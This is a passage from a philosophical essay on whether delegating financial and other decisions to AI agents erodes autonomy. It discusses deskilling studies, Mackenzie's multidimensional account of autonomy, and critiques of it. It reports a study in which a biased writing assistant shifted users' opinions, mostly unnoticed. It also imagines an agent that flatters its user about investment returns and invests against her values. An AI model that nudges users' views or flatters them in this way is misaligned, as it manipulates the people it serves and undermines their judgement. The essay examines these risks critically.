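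She would need to know something about insurance to notice that omission, and relying on the agent may have weakened that knowledge. In one study, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to do tasks unaided. In another, auditors who had mostly worked with support systems were less able to perform audit tasks than others with similar experience. Doctors have reported less confidence in their own diagnoses after relying on AI. Buijsman and colleagues therefore distinguish losing a skill from losing the confidence to use it. Ana could lose either. She might still be able to spot the missing medicine but assume that the agent knows best.

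An experiment by Darvishi and colleagues (2024) is more direct evidence of lost skill, but weaker than it first appears. Students gave feedback on one another's work with an AI tool that prompted them to improve their comments. After the researchers removed the tool, the comments were shorter and more generic, and more of them needed revision. But the experiment compared these comments with ones the same students wrote with help, and they would probably have done worse without help even if they had lost no skill. As Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment also didn't follow anyone over a long period. It suggests that the students hadn't learned to do without the prompts.

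Candelon and colleagues (2023) found that the quality of consultants' problem-solving was 23% lower when a language model wrote the first draft of a report than when the consultants wrote it themselves. This drop occurred while the model was helping, so it doesn't show what the consultants could do afterwards. It is still a warning about Ana's Sundays, because correcting someone else's finished work can be harder than it looks. None of these studies shows how much an adult would forget in ten years, or how quickly she could relearn it.

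Ana's values may also have shifted without her noticing. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) gave people a writing assistant biased towards one side and asked them to write about whether social media is good for society. People who used it were more likely than a control group to argue for that side, and to express the same view when asked for their opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023), people who had classified medical images with a biased assistant kept making more errors after it was gone, though the researchers tested them on only one further task.

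An opinion about social media is much less central to a person than their deepest commitments, but Buijsman and colleagues argue that small shifts could add up. They also argue that people can't judge whether a change in their values fits who they are unless they can become aware of it. Ana originally wanted no debt. If she has spent ten years reading congratulations on her investment returns in her summaries, she may now care about getting richer and believe she always did. Rereading her original instructions, if she kept them, could help her notice the change.

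Buijsman and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, giving people a task of their own instead of asking them to correct the machine's work. In standard breast screening, two radiologists examine the same images. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) replaced one radiologist with an AI system that worked independently, and sent the patient for further tests if either raised a concern. Screening became more sensitive, and the remaining radiologist kept practising the whole job. Ana could choose her own insurer once a year before looking at the agent's choice, and then compare the two. She would miss an evening of choir practice, but she would maintain her skill and might catch a mistake by the agent.

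Without any such practice, Ana's self-governance has declined in money matters, though probably not in her friendships or her singing. Her self-trust may also have declined, or it may have stayed too high. Mackenzie notes that people sometimes trust themselves more than they should, as teenagers do. Ana may be doing the same when she says, after ten years, "I could take it all back tomorrow."

### Which of two people has lost more

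To compare how much Carla and Farid have each lost, suppose we score each dimension from 0 to 2. For simplicity, we count the provider's campaign only against Carla's self-governance and the banks' behaviour only against Farid's self-determination. Carla then gets 2 for self-determination, 0 for self-governance and 2 for self-authorisation, while Farid gets 0, 2 and 2. These scores are illustrative and not Mackenzie's, and the zeros are too low for either person.

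Carla and Farid both total 4. If we think self-determination matters twice as much as the other dimensions, Carla has 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 and Farid has 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. If we double self-governance instead, Carla has 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 and Farid has 0 + 4 + 2 = 6. Their order reverses even though we have learned nothing new about either of them.

The dimension under which a single fact is counted matters as much as the weights. Mackenzie counts manipulation against freedom, so it would be reasonable to lower Carla's self-determination score to 1. She then scores 3 to Farid's 4 when the weights are equal, and doubling the weight of self-determination only ties them.

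Adding the scores assumes that a high score in one dimension can make up for a low one in another. If we instead required a score of at least 1 in every dimension, Carla and Farid would both fail.

Some comparisons come out the same whatever positive weights we choose. Ana scores 2 in all three dimensions. She does at least as well as Farid in every dimension and better in one, so she ranks above him, and she ranks above Carla for the same reason. The weights matter only when each of two people does better than the other in some dimension, and theorists in this debate also tend to disagree about those cases.

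For Mackenzie, how much weight each dimension gets depends on the purpose of the judgement. A court deciding whether Farid needs a guardian should look at his competence, and it will find that he doesn't need one. A banking regulator should look at his lack of alternatives, and a consumer agency investigating Carla's provider should look at how her wish to delegate arose. None of these bodies needs to decide which of the two is more autonomous. Mackenzie's answer helps less when Carla or Farid asks a friend, "Do I still run my own life?" That question is personal and covers a whole life, and Mackenzie gives no formula for weighing the dimensions.

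### Whether the profiles settle the dispute

According to its abstract, Mackenzie's later chapter *Relational autonomy* offers the multidimensional analysis as "a possible resolution" of the disputes between procedural and substantive theories, and between theories on which autonomy depends only on the person's mind and those on which it also depends on their circumstances. The analysis can accommodate both Christman's verdict on Farid and Oshana's. But Oshana treats the power Farid lacks as necessary for autonomy, not just as one dimension of it, and recording its absence in a profile doesn't show whether she is right.

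According to Penczek, Mackenzie holds that poor external conditions shouldn't be the only ground for denying that someone is autonomous, and she seems to think that weak self-governance is usually the hardest to make up for. She would therefore disagree with Oshana about Farid, but would agree that his autonomy is diminished and that his society owes him something better.

Extreme cases give her some support. A man in a coma may have every legal right, a good hospital and a family that respects him, but nobody would say that he governs himself. A political prisoner who thinks clearly and refuses to recant has lost almost all his options, but many people would say that he still governs himself in an important way. So autonomy seems to require some minimum of self-governance, but it is less clear that it requires a minimum of self-determination.

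This doesn't put Farid ahead of Carla. The argument for giving self-governance priority is really about competence, which the man in the coma lacks and Carla has. Her problem is authenticity, which Penczek thinks Mackenzie's account lets us leave out of some assessments. If we scored the two conditions separately, Carla would get 2 for competence and 0 for authenticity, and her self-governance would look less bad.

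Penczek also finds a gap in the account that matters particularly for delegation. The seven conditions describe a person and her position, so someone can meet them all and still make a decision that goes against her own values. He proposes adding a condition that the particular decision should fit her practical identity. Without it, Ana could meet every condition on the day her agent invests her savings in a company she despises. Her skills played no part in that choice, so the fact that she has them doesn't show that the choice fits her values.

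A defender of Mackenzie could say that it is a mistake to demand a single verdict. Doctors assess a patient's eyesight and blood pressure separately and treat what is wrong, without combining the results into one measure of health. Penczek likewise considers it a strength of the account that it identifies particular deficits, which helps people design support for them. This is a good reply if we want to help Esther or Farid. It is less satisfying as a reply to Oshana, because a defender can answer any counterexample to a proposed condition by giving that condition less weight in that context. This flexibility makes the account difficult to refute, but it also means that the account rules out less.

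The dimensions affect one another, so a person's profile may change over time. Mackenzie thinks that when others refuse to treat people as entitled to decide, those people may come to respect and trust themselves less, and eventually lose some of the skills they need to govern themselves. Farid is content now and thinks as clearly as Ana. But if no bank, clinic or employer wants to hear from him for ten years, he may stop thinking of his money as something he can have views about. That possibility is a reason to address the banks' behaviour early, even for someone who thinks self-governance matters more.
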